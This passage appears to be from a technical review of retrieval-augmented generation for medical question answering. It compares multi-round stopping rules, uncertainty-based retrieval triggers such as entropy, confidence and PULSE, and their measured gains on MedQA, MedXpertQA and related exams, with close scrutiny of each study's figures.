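Each search looks for passages similar in meaning to the sub-question and also follows a graph of medical terms and their relations, which a language model extracted from the textbooks. In one example, a man who has explored caves in Mexico becomes agitated and sensitive to light. The passages connect his symptoms to rabies, while the graph connects caves to bats and bats to rabies. The next round can search for how the rabies virus reaches the brain.

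The system combines the two ranked lists with this score for each passage $d$:

$$S(d) = \frac{1}{\eta + \text{rank}_{\text{graph}}(d)} + \frac{1}{\eta + \text{rank}_{\text{text}}(d)}$$

The constant $\eta$ keeps the top few ranks from dominating the score. If $\eta$ is 60, a passage ranked third in both lists scores 0.032, higher than the 0.025 for a passage ranked first in one list and fiftieth in the other.

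The ablation used GPT-4o-mini, which scored 80.3% on MedQA without any retrieval:

| Search path | One round | Several rounds | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 78.5% | 76.4% | −2.1 |
| Text only | 75.5% | 80.5% | +5.0 |
| Both | 78.7% | 82.9% | +4.2 |

Every single-round version did worse than no retrieval, so part of the gain from later rounds only made up for the damage done by the first search. The full system lost 1.6 points with one round and gained 4.2 from the later ones, finishing 2.6 points ahead. On MMLU-Med, the full system lowered the model's accuracy from 88.9% to 86.8%. The textbooks contained more that was new to Llama-3-8B, and its MedQA score rose from 57.7% to 72.2%. But i-MedRAG brought the same model to 71.8%, so the graph added little there.

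In their ablation, Wan and colleagues seem to have partly compared different systems instead of switching parts of their own on and off. The text-only rows have exactly the same scores on all three exams as MedRAG and i-MedRAG, and the single-round graph row matches another published system. In a separate test with Llama, accuracy rose up to the third round and then stayed flat or dipped slightly.

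### MedVRAG and the decision to stop

*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) describes MedVRAG, a system that lets the model choose when to stop. It searches images of about 350,000 pages from journal articles, because extracting the text often garbles tables and loses figures. A search program picks 2,000 pages, and a language model reads their summaries and ranks the best 100. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can read images, then looks at the top ten pages and the top 20 summaries.

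The model writes either an answer, which ends the process, or a new query with notes on what it has found so far. The notes go into the next prompt. In the third round, the prompt requires an answer. Before then, the model itself decides whether it has enough information to stop, and no program computes an uncertainty score.

| Version | MedQA | Average of four exams |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.4% | 72.8% |
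| One round, extracted text | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| One round, page images | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| Up to three rounds, without notes | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Up to three rounds, with notes | 79.4% | 78.6% |

The full system gained 8.0 points on MedQA and 5.8 on average. Rounds and notes together account for 3.6 of the 8.0 points, or about 46 questions. The first search accounts for the rest. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat the smaller differences as suggestive.

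Across the four exams, 61.4% of questions ended after the first round, 24.8% after the second and 13.8% after the third. Accuracy in these groups was 81.0%, 74.5% and 70.2%. Here too, harder questions take more rounds, so the decline does not show that the extra rounds reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest rerunning the questions that took more than one round with a single round, to measure the benefit of the extra rounds. Their single-round version has already answered the same questions, so comparing the two sets of answers would give a good estimate.

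The model is poor at detecting its own errors. About one in five answers it gave after the first round were wrong. It requested no further search for any of these wrong answers, which made up roughly half of all the errors.

On MedQA, Chen and colleagues report that the second round corrected about 7.6% of the errors left by the first, and the third round about 2.5%. These figures don't fit the ablation well. The single-round version made about 308 errors, so the two extra rounds would have corrected about 31, but the ablation shows 46 more right answers. The percentages may use a different starting point. Extra rounds can also reduce accuracy, since one rater attributed 14.9% of the final errors to new queries that had drifted off topic.

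Huang and colleagues' SEMA-RAG works similarly. After each search, the model checks whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, lists what is missing. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 77.5% on MedQA without retrieval, 83.6% with one round of SEMA-RAG, and 90.0% with a limit of two rounds. Two other steps contributed to the 6.1-point gain from the single-round version. The model first lists the patient's relevant circumstances, and it writes a report weighing the evidence before it answers.

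Training a separate model to decide when to stop has so far saved few searches. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, tested a small model of this kind on general-knowledge questions. The model cut the number of searches by 3.7%, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

### Rounds without search

None of the comparisons so far separates the effect of searching again from the effect of answering again. *From Conflict to Consensus* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MA-RAG, which comes closest. Like the system tested in *Unanimously Wrong*, MA-RAG stops once eight sampled answers agree, which is equivalent to an entropy threshold of zero. Each search uses four queries, and the next prompt contains the retrieved passages and the eight earlier answers. The team also ran these rounds without search. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B.

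| Version | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.1% | 16.1% |
| Vote over eight answers, one round | 73.2% | 16.5% |
| Up to eight rounds, no search | 74.7% | 16.3% |
| Up to eight rounds, with search | 77.1% | 19.2% |
| The same, with earlier answers ranked by quality | 77.1% | 22.2% |

Of the 6.0 points gained on MedQA, voting added 2.1, rereading the earlier answers added 1.5, and search added 2.4, so more than half of the gain required no new information. On MedXpertQA, voting and rereading added almost nothing, while search added 2.9 points. This is a difference of only 14 of the 490 questions tested, but we would expect this pattern if the model lacks the facts that a harder exam requires. The ranking in the last row relies on a small model trained on exam questions with known answers, so the gain from ranking doesn't come from the rounds.

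For the larger Qwen3-32B, rounds without search raised MedQA accuracy from 80.8% to 83.6%, and accuracy with search was about the same, at 83.5%. Med-Gemini was even stronger before it searched, so some of its gain may also have come from repeated sampling. But this comparison is only suggestive, because Med-Gemini searched the open web and its training included search results.

The full system's score on MedQA rose from 73.2% with a limit of one round to 76.0% with two and 77.1% with four, and was no higher with eight. MA-RAG used much more computation than generating a single answer. On MedXpertQA, it generated about 12,800 tokens and took 71 seconds per question, compared with 514 tokens and 6 seconds for a single answer.

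### AdaThink-Med and longer reasoning

A model can also respond to uncertainty by thinking for longer instead of searching. *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy to train AdaThink-Med to do this. It averages next-token entropy over the most uncertain fifth of the tokens in the reasoning, rather than measuring the spread of final answers.

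During training, the model answers each question eight times. A program rescales the entropy of each attempt to a value $\tilde H_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes the question's difficulty:

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} c_i\,\big[\alpha(1-\tilde H_i) + (1-\alpha)\big]$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$, normally 0.5, sets the weight of entropy. If six of the eight answers are right and each has a rescaled entropy of 0.4, the difficulty is $1 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. Training rewards right answers for being short on easier questions, and wrong answers for being long on harder ones, to encourage more reasoning there. The trained model then adjusts the length of its answers without calculating entropy again.

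AdaThink-Med cut the average reply of a Qwen model from 497 to 106 tokens over six medical exams, with almost no change in accuracy. A Llama model's replies shrank from 410 to 64 tokens, and its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Its accuracy on MedQA fell further, from 72.5% to 67.0%, though Rui and colleagues call the losses minimal.

The length of the model's replies doesn't track difficulty very closely either. By the paper's measure, MedXpertQA is the hardest of the six exams and MedQA is one of the easiest, yet the Llama model wrote 35 tokens on MedXpertQA and 36 on MedQA. Entropy mainly made the replies shorter. With no weight on entropy, the Qwen model averaged 55.3% accuracy with 196 tokens, compared with 55.0% and 106 tokens at the normal setting. At full weight, accuracy fell to 52.7%.

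In the training data, high entropy at the start of this training flagged 62% of the wrong answers and 28% of the right ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67 for that single cut-off. The other 38% of wrong answers were confident, so the entropy of a single attempt can't reveal them.

### Stopping rules and gains compared

The gains in this table are in percentage points on MedQA. The fifth column shows each system's gain over the same base model without retrieval, and the last shows its gain over a single round of search.

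| System | Stopping rule | Source searched | Rounds | Gain over no retrieval, by base model | Gain over one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini | Entropy at or below a threshold | Web | Up to 4 | 3.9 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, retrained) | Shown only in a chart |
| i-MedRAG | Fixed number | Textbooks, StatPearls | Tuned for each model | 4.6 (GPT-3.5), 8.9 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 3.1, 7.1 |
| Hybrid-IR | Fixed number | Textbooks | 3 | 2.6 (GPT-4o-mini), 14.5 (Llama-3-8B) | 4.2 (GPT-4o-mini) |
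| MedVRAG | Model chooses to answer | Page images of journal articles | Up to 3 | 8.0 (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) | 3.6 |
| SEMA-RAG | Model judges the evidence sufficient | Textbooks, StatPearls | Up to 2 | 12.4 (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 6.4 |
| MA-RAG | All eight answers agree | Textbooks, StatPearls, PubMed, Wikipedia | Up to 8 | 6.0 (Qwen3-8B) | No matched test |

These results do not rank the stopping rules, because the base model alone can change the gain about threefold. With the same rule and the same sources, SEMA-RAG gained between 8.6 and 25.3 points on MedQA across five models. Weak models also have more errors to correct. MedVRAG gained more points than Med-Gemini (8.0 against 3.9) but removed a slightly smaller share of its errors (28% against 30%), so their order depends on the measure.

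The starting scores are just as inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues list an earlier result of 50.8% for GPT-3.5 with chain of thought and no examples, but measured 65.0% themselves. i-MedRAG gained 4.6 points over their measurement, but would have gained 19 over the earlier result. The systems also search different sources, and a poor result may mean that the textbooks lacked the answer rather than that the system stopped at the wrong time. A fair test of stopping rules would change only the rule and keep the model, sources and query-writing method fixed.

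## Controlled comparisons of when to retrieve

A good trigger picks out the questions on which search will change a wrong answer to a right one. Predicting which answers are wrong is not enough, because search leaves many mistakes uncorrected and makes some right answers wrong. Several experiments have compared triggers with controls that the Med-Gemini ablation lacked, such as searching on every question or on a random selection. On general-knowledge questions, uncertainty-guided search has usually beaten searching on every question by a point or two. There is less evidence from medical exams, where entropy and similar scores have mostly performed poorly.

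### Predicting error and predicting benefit

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 exam questions correctly without search. Searching on every question would help on 12, by turning a wrong answer into a right one, and hurt on 6, by doing the reverse. Two triggers each select 30 questions:

| Rule | Questions searched | Wrong answers among them | Helped | Hurt | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
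| Never search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Always search | 100 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 76 |
| Trigger A | 30 | 24 | 5 | 3 | 72 |
| Trigger B | 30 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 79 |

Trigger A is much better at predicting error. It catches 24 of the 30 wrong answers and flags only 6 right ones, for an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.62 for trigger B. Yet trigger B gains nine points and trigger A only two. This could happen if trigger A mostly finds errors that search can't correct, such as faulty calculations or questions about diseases that the documents don't cover.

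Compared with searching every time, a trigger gains a point for each harmful search it skips and loses a point for each helpful one. Trigger B skips five harmful searches and two helpful ones, so it scores three points higher than constant search. If search never did harm, no trigger could be more accurate than constant search, and a trigger would only be useful for reducing the number of searches.

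Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, express the condition for a single question as

$$P_{\text{ret}} \cdot P_{\text{gen}} > P_{\text{param}}$$

Here $P_{\text{param}}$ is the chance that the model answers correctly from memory, $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance that the search finds the right passage, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the chance that the model then answers correctly. If the search succeeds 60% of the time and the model uses a good passage correctly 80% of the time, the left side is 48%, so search helps only when the model's chance of answering correctly from memory is below 48%.

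An uncertainty score estimates only the right side of this condition. That is enough if the left side is similar for every question, but a question about a rare disease may lower both sides. If the model has a 15% chance of answering correctly on its own and the search finds a useful passage 10% of the time, searching lowers the chance of a correct answer even though the model is probably wrong without it. The formula somewhat overstates this harm because it assumes that a bad passage always leads to a wrong answer, while in practice a model can ignore it. Lin and colleagues describe a similar distinction for AI systems that act in many steps, where the chance of failure matters less than whether acting now would change the outcome.

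A retrieval trigger can identify hard questions without improving many answers. On the mathematics problems in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the model chose to retrieve mostly when problems were complex or uncertain, but retrieval corrected only six (2.5%) of the answers that had been wrong without it.

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, measured the benefit of retrieval directly on 3,000 general-knowledge questions. They ran GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on each question with and without retrieval, and separately asked each model for a provisional answer and its confidence. Low confidence predicted with an AUROC of 0.628 whether retrieval would improve the answer. The rank correlation between confidence and the quality of the final answer was 0.28 to 0.31, depending on the model. The correlation between uncertainty and the benefit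 of retrieval was about half that, at 0.13 to 0.17.

### Triggers on general-knowledge questions

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (2025). They tested 35 methods with Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of 500 questions, using Wikipedia as the source. Eight were published systems for deciding when to retrieve, and 27 were general uncertainty scores. For each score, they trained a classifier to predict whether the model would be wrong without retrieval, and retrieved once if the classifier predicted an error.

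One of the best scores for final accuracy was lexical similarity, which measures how much several sampled answers overlap in wording. Its results show where a trigger can help:

| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Lexical similarity | Share of questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 58% |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 96% |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 64.6% | 22% |
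| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 37.6% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 95% |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% |

The trigger beats constant retrieval by one point on average. Most of that gain comes from TriviaQA, where the model knows many answers and retrieval lowers the score overall. On four of the other sets, the trigger searches on at least 95% of the questions, so it is almost the same as constant retrieval. The trigger predicts whether the model will be wrong, not whether retrieval will help. On MuSiQue, the model gets nearly 90% of the questions wrong, so the trigger searches on every question, although retrieval slightly lowers the score.

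Across the 27 scores, a score's rank for predicting error correlated at 0.65 with its rank for final accuracy. Scores based on sampled answers tended to give higher accuracy, while those based on token probabilities tended to predict error better. But the differences in accuracy were tiny. The five scores that Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined most closely averaged between 39.1% and 39.4%.

DRAGIN, one of the eight published systems, shows even more clearly that final accuracy is a poor measure of a trigger. It retrieves when the model is uncertain about an important token, builds its query from the words the model was attending to, and can retrieve several times. Its average accuracy was 41.1%, higher than with any of the five scores, but its average AUROC for predicting error was only 0.52. Its advantage came mainly from questions that require several facts, where it searched two or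 three times. Better queries and extra searches could explain that advantage even if its trigger was no better than chance at choosing when to search.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report that uncertainty scores need few model calls, at most two per question. Their figure for lexical similarity equals one call for an answer plus one more for each retrieval, so it seems to leave out the extra samples needed to compute the score.

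*Decide Then Retrieve* used the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a single answer as its score, which requires no extra samples. Averaged over five sets of questions, the full system beat ordinary constant retrieval by 2.1 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 1.4 points with the 72-billion-parameter one. But it also searches differently, running one search with the question and another with a passage the model has written, then keeping the documents that match both.

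In the ablation, adding the trigger to the new search method raised average accuracy by 0.03 points for the small model and 0.43 for the large one. The large model gained 1.5 points on TriviaQA but lost 0.6 on Natural Questions. The trigger's main benefit was fewer searches. At a higher threshold, the large model searched on 70.5% of the questions and still scored half a point more than when it searched on every question. Chen, Qi and colleagues also found that retrieval lowered accuracy on the questions with the lowest uncertainty and helped more as uncertainty rose. This is evidence that uncertainty can predict the benefit of retrieval, at least when the source is Wikipedia and the questions ask for simple facts.

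Only one of these experiments used semantic entropy to trigger retrieval and reported a sizeable gain. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) tested this trigger in July with Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions. The semantic entropy trigger beat no retrieval by 5.9 points and constant retrieval by 3.3. A score based on token entropies beat the same baselines by 4.7 and 2.1 points. Constant retrieval therefore added only 2.6 points over no retrieval, so retrieval must have done more harm than good on the questions that the semantic entropy trigger skipped.

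These preliminary results take up one paragraph, which omits the accuracies, the share of questions searched, and how the team set the threshold. The team also didn't compare its trigger with a random one. The model dates from 2023, and poor passages might mislead a newer one less easily, leaving fewer harmful searches to avoid.

Dey and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that disagreement should lead to search. They distinguish a missing fact, such as the coach of an obscure football club, from competing facts, such as the many recent coaches of Chelsea. In their view, a model should retrieve a missing fact but reason more about competing ones. They propose using the model's internal activity to measure the two separately, but haven't reported testing this. If they are right, a split vote between two familiar diagnoses may need more reasoning rather than a search.

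As a control, Sah and colleagues used retrieval on randomly chosen questions, matching the number the confidence trigger selected for each model and dataset. On F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, the trigger scored 48.3, random selection 45.9, retrieval on every question 46.7 and no retrieval 40.1. Always choosing the better of the answers with and without retrieval would have scored 52.3.

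Some of the trigger's apparent advantage must come from differences in prompts or from chance, rather than from choosing questions well. With the trigger, GPT-5.5 searched on 98.5% of the questions but still scored 1.6 points higher than with constant retrieval, the same gain as the average over all three models. On one dataset it searched on every question and still scored 1.5 points higher. The trigger's scores came from a separate run with an extra step, in which the model gave a provisional answer. The same problem affects the comparison with random selection, which reused answers from the runs without that step.

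The gains are easier to compare side by side. The figures for Sah and colleagues are F1 points, and the others are accuracy points.

| Experiment | Trigger | Share searched | Gain over no retrieval | Gain over constant retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Lexical similarity of samples | 78% | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| Chen, Qi and colleagues, 72B model | Token probabilities | 84% | 8.4 | 0.4 |
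| Dey and colleagues | Semantic entropy | Not given | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Sah and colleagues | Stated confidence | 79% | 8.2 | 1.6 |

Most of the benefit comes from retrieving at all. Choosing when to retrieve adds little and doesn't always save computation. The confidence trigger of Sah and colleagues fetched 20% fewer passages than constant retrieval but used 28% more tokens, because every question needed a provisional answer first. Answer entropy needs several such answers, so it would have to avoid many compute-intensive searches to reduce total computation.

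### She and colleagues on three medical exams

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test on medical questions, run in November. Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 questions from each of three exams: MedQA, the health and biology parts of MMLU-Pro, and MedXpertQA. It answered each question once without search and once with five retrieved documents. The main confidence score was the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely option letters, computed from a single pass.

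| Exam | No search | Always search | Gain, in points | AUROC of the margin for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 0.506 |

She and her colleagues call it a paradox that confidence predicts error well where search adds little, and not at all where search adds most. On MedXpertQA, no threshold on the margin did better than searching on every question. They conclude that a medical system should search by default unless tests on similar questions have shown that its confidence is reliable.

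They also compared five scores on 200 of the MedXpertQA questions. Three came from the option probabilities, including answer-token entropy, and had AUROCs of about 0.39, so the model was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Stated confidence also had an AUROC of 0.39. The fifth score, which is similar to sample consistency, was the share of five samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.7, that matched the model's greedy answer. Its AUROC was 0.522.

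Attempts to repair the margin did no better. The best attempt combined a weighting by resemblance to MedQA questions with a correction based on rank, and raised the margin's AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507. The weighting alone lowered it to 0.503. Two of the attempts could not have worked, because a correction that keeps the questions in the same order can't change the AUROC, and reversing the order can only turn 0.506 into 0.494.

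### Problems in the figures

The paper counts how often search helped and hurt, and these counts don't match the gains it reports:

| Exam | Helped | Hurt | Net change by these counts | Net change implied by the accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 23 | 17 | +6 | +12 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11 | 13 | −2 | −7 |
| MedXpertQA | 66 | 13 | +53 | +56 |

No single number of questions would reconcile the two columns, so at least some of the figures are wrong. The discrepancy hardly matters for MedXpertQA, because search helped about five times as often as it hurt. It matters a great deal for MedQA, where search helped 23 times and hurt 17 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in ten, so the counts don't show that search helped overall.

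The AUROCs also vary between tables. The margin's AUROC on MedXpertQA is 0.506 in one place and 0.45 in another, and on MMLU-Pro it is 0.891 and 0.83. In the 200-question test, it is 0.391 on MedXpertQA, though that may partly reflect the smaller sample. In every version, the margin predicts error well on the two easier exams and no better than chance on MedXpertQA.

The test of sampled answers is too small to support a strong conclusion. Accuracy was about 15%, so only about 30 of the 200 answers were right. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.64 for the AUROC of 0.522. Agreement is therefore unlikely to predict error on MedXpertQA as well as the margin does on MedQA, but it could still be a weak signal. The test also used only five samples per question and measured agreement rather than entropy.

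She and her colleagues attribute the result to the model giving the same wrong answer in every sample. Such confident errors may well be the cause, but an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove it. The samples could also have varied widely whether the model's answer was right or wrong, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed.

The accuracy of the triggered systems is also hard to explain. On the 200 questions, constant search scored 27.0%, a random trigger 19.4%, and four of the five confidence triggers exactly 17.5%. She and colleagues say they chose the best threshold after the fact, but each trigger could then have matched constant search by searching on every question, as happened in their test on all 500 questions. The 17.5% must therefore come from some other threshold.

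If the model scored about 15% without search, as it did on the full set, searching on a random 37% of these questions would give a score of about 19.4%, and searching on a random 21% would give about 17.5%. The confidence triggers may therefore have scored lower than the random one only because they searched less often. A fair comparison would use the same number of searches for each trigger, as Sah and colleagues did.

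The documents also came from an unusual source. All 10,000 were from the MedQA training set, so they were probably solved exam questions rather than reference texts. This may explain why search added little on MedQA, but it makes the large gain on MedXpertQA harder to explain, since the documents came from an easier exam. Solved questions in a prompt can help by showing the model how to approach similar questions, even if they contain none of the facts it lacks. Adding five unrelated exam questions to each prompt would have tested this.

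Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, inserted unrelated documents to see how they changed models' confidence on questions from MedMCQA. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5, three unrelated documents lowered the average answer-token entropy of wrong answers from 1.09 to 0.49 nats. For Llama 2 70B, the average rose slightly, from 1.28 to 1.31. If a model behaves like Phi-3.5, a system that searches until entropy falls could stop after a useless search.

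### Which of the conclusions survive

The main contrast holds for Qwen2.5-32B. Adding documents improved its MedXpertQA score far more than its MedQA score, and its option probabilities predicted error on MedQA but not on MedXpertQA. The advice to search every time on MedXpertQA also holds for this model, although accuracy on exam questions can't show that always searching would be safer for patients.

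The main reason for that advice is that the model gets nearly every question wrong, which leaves little to gain from predicting error, even with a much better AUROC. It got about 426 of the 500 MedXpertQA questions wrong, so a trigger that predicted error perfectly would search on all of these and skip only the other 74, or 15%. That trigger would avoid all 13 cases in which searching turned a right answer wrong, and so would beat constant search by 2.6 points.

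A trigger that predicted benefit could skip many more searches, because only 66 of the 500 questions needed one. She and colleagues don't measure how well their scores predict benefit. Their tables also don't give the accuracy of a triggered system on MedQA, where the confidence score predicted error well and where skipping the 17 searches that hurt could have added 3.4 points to the accuracy of always searching. The paper therefore doesn't test whether a good predictor of error makes a good trigger on a medical exam.

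The claim that the paradox holds across models is weaker still. She and colleagues tested five larger models on 200 questions from each exam, using stated confidence because the service they used restricted access to token probabilities:

| Model | MedQA, no search | AUROC, MedQA | MedXpertQA, no search | AUROC, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
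| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |

For three of the five models, stated confidence follows the pattern of predicting errors well on MedQA and poorly on MedXpertQA. For DeepSeek and Kimi, it was close to useless on both, although DeepSeek made only eight mistakes on its MedQA questions, too few for a reliable AUROC. The paper doesn't report accuracy with search for any of the five, so the replication can't show that search helps these models most where their confidence predicts errors poorly. It does show that stated confidence is a poor guide on MedXpertQA, which is not surprising because it had already done badly on easier exams.

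### What current MedQA scores leave for search

The five models in the replication scored between 87% and 96% on MedQA without search. The newest results are slightly higher. In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues recorded 96.86% for GPT-6.1 Sol at its low setting, or 40 mistakes on 1,273 questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on US licensing exam questions in a *Nature Medicine* study. In the same study, two specialised tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 89.6% and 88.4%.

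Search cut Med-Gemini's errors by 30%. The same reduction would correct about 12 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 40 mistakes and raise its score by 0.9 points, but the gain would disappear if search also made 1% of its right answers wrong. A strong model therefore needs a selective trigger for search more than a weak model does. MedQA is poorly suited to testing such a trigger, because any trigger could add at most about three points and some of the remaining mistakes may come from faulty exam questions.

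The top models' scores are also too close to rank. On the Vals AI leaderboard of April 2026, less than 0.7 points separated the first model from the tenth. A trigger that improved one of them by half a point would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Other medical exams leave more room for improvement. According to *From Small to Large*, the best score on PubMedQA has risen only from 81.2% to 81.6% since 2023. On MedXpertQA, the five models that She and colleagues tested still got 42.5% to 69.5% of the questions wrong.

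### PULSE and retrieval during reasoning

A trigger can also start a search in the middle of a chain of thought. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that checks each step of the reasoning as the model finishes it. If a step seems to contain a factual error, the system searches for relevant facts and has the model rewrite the step.

PULSE uses the model's internal states. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, or vector. For each step, PULSE averages these vectors over the step's tokens, which gives one vector $h^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$. It then measures how sharply the vector turns and how far it moves from one layer to the next:

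$$\hat\alpha^{(l)} = \frac{\angle\big(h^{(l)}, h^{(l+1)}\big)}{\angle\big(h^{(s)}, h^{(e)}\big)}, \qquad \Delta m^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(e)} - h^{(s)}\rVert}$$

PULSE uses layers $s$ through $e$, which are mostly the middle and late layers. Dividing by the overall change makes different steps comparable. In steps with factual errors, the vectors tended to change less steadily across the layers. A small neural network learned this pattern from 4,348 steps that a GPT model had labelled as correct or faulty, with some checking by graduate students.

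On medical exam questions, PULSE identified faulty steps with an AUROC of 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B, while average token entropy scored 0.63 and 0.54. The gap for Qwen was wider on biology questions, which came from a different exam than the training data. There, PULSE scored 0.73 and average token entropy scored 0.47.

Zhao and colleagues then compared PULSE with three other ways of timing retrieval. IRCoT retrieves at every step. Their version of DRAGIN retrieves when the highest token entropy within a step passes a threshold. SeaKR samples several continuations of the step and retrieves when the model's internal states vary too much between them. The table gives averages over four sets of questions: MedMCQA, the health and biology parts of MMLU-Pro, and difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. The PULSE figures are for the version that puts retrieved facts before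 the question.

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Retrievals per question | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.3% | 0 | 57.4% | 0 |
| IRCoT, every step | 69.3% | 5.1 | 70.0% | 7.7 |
| DRAGIN, token entropy | 61.0% | 4.0 | 58.2% | 3.0 |
| SeaKR, varying internal states | 64.0% | 3.0 | 61.9% | 3.8 |
| PULSE | 70.0% | 2.7 | 68.9% | 2.2 |

PULSE scores about the same as retrieving at every step, with 46% fewer retrievals for Qwen and 72% fewer for Llama. DRAGIN retrieves more often than PULSE but scores only one or two points higher than using no retrieval. On the *JAMA* cases, DRAGIN lowers Llama's accuracy from 53.5% to 51.5%.

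A random control makes the role of timing clearer. On the *JAMA* cases with Qwen, Zhao and colleagues replaced PULSE's trigger with one that fired after 55% of the steps, chosen by chance, and left everything else the same:

| Method on *JAMA* cases | Accuracy | Retrievals per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 50.3% | 0 |
| DRAGIN | 53.7% | 5.7 |
| IRCoT, every step | 53.9% | 4.4 |
| Random steps | 55.3% | 2.8 |
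| PULSE | 58.8% | 3.0 |

PULSE beats random timing by 3.5 points with nearly the same number of retrievals. DRAGIN does slightly worse than random timing with twice as many retrievals, but it also writes its queries differently, so token entropy may not be the only cause. Token entropy differs from answer entropy because it can be high when a model could phrase a step in several ways, even if its sampled answers all give the same diagnosis.

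These gains depend on an unusually helpful source. GPT-5.1 wrote the facts in advance for each set of questions, using the questions, the correct answers and a model's reasoning. Its instructions were to supply the facts needed to support each step, including corrections to likely misconceptions. Zhao and colleagues removed statements that gave away an answer, but the collection is still far more likely than an ordinary textbook to contain the missing fact. Retrieval at every step raised Qwen's accuracy on MedMCQA from 57.0% to 85.3%, many times the gain that medical systems usually get from search.

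In one published case, the retrieved fact closely matched the question, which was what to do next for an eight-year-old girl with abnormal membranes in both eyes. Both described a "spiculated appearance" and tissue projecting forward into the eye. The fact also included the name of the disease, neurofibromatosis type 2. After retrieving it, the model correctly chose a family history and genetic testing. A rival trigger started the search one step earlier and retrieved facts about surgery for the same disease, after which the model wrongly chose an operation. The example illustrates why timing can matter, but a real search would rarely return such a precise match.

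With public sources, the advantage is much smaller. On 500 *JAMA* cases with medical textbooks as the source, every method lowered accuracy, from 51.4% without retrieval to 47.6% with PULSE, 45.4% with retrieval at every step and 42.4% with SeaKR. PULSE lowered accuracy the least largely because it searched least. The textbooks apparently lacked the details these cases required, which no retrieval trigger could supply.

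On 600 MedQA questions with StatPearls as the source, PULSE scored 63.5%, against 61.7% without retrieval and 61.3% for both SeaKR and retrieval at every step. PULSE averaged about one retrieval per question and made none on 38% of them. This is the most realistic of the comparisons, but PULSE answered only 11 more questions correctly than the model did without retrieval, and the comparison didn't include DRAGIN.

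Detecting differences this small requires larger tests. On about 22% of the *JAMA* cases, either PULSE or retrieval at every step answered correctly and the other did not. At that rate, a study would need about 4,400 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between triggers, more than three times the size of the MedQA test set.
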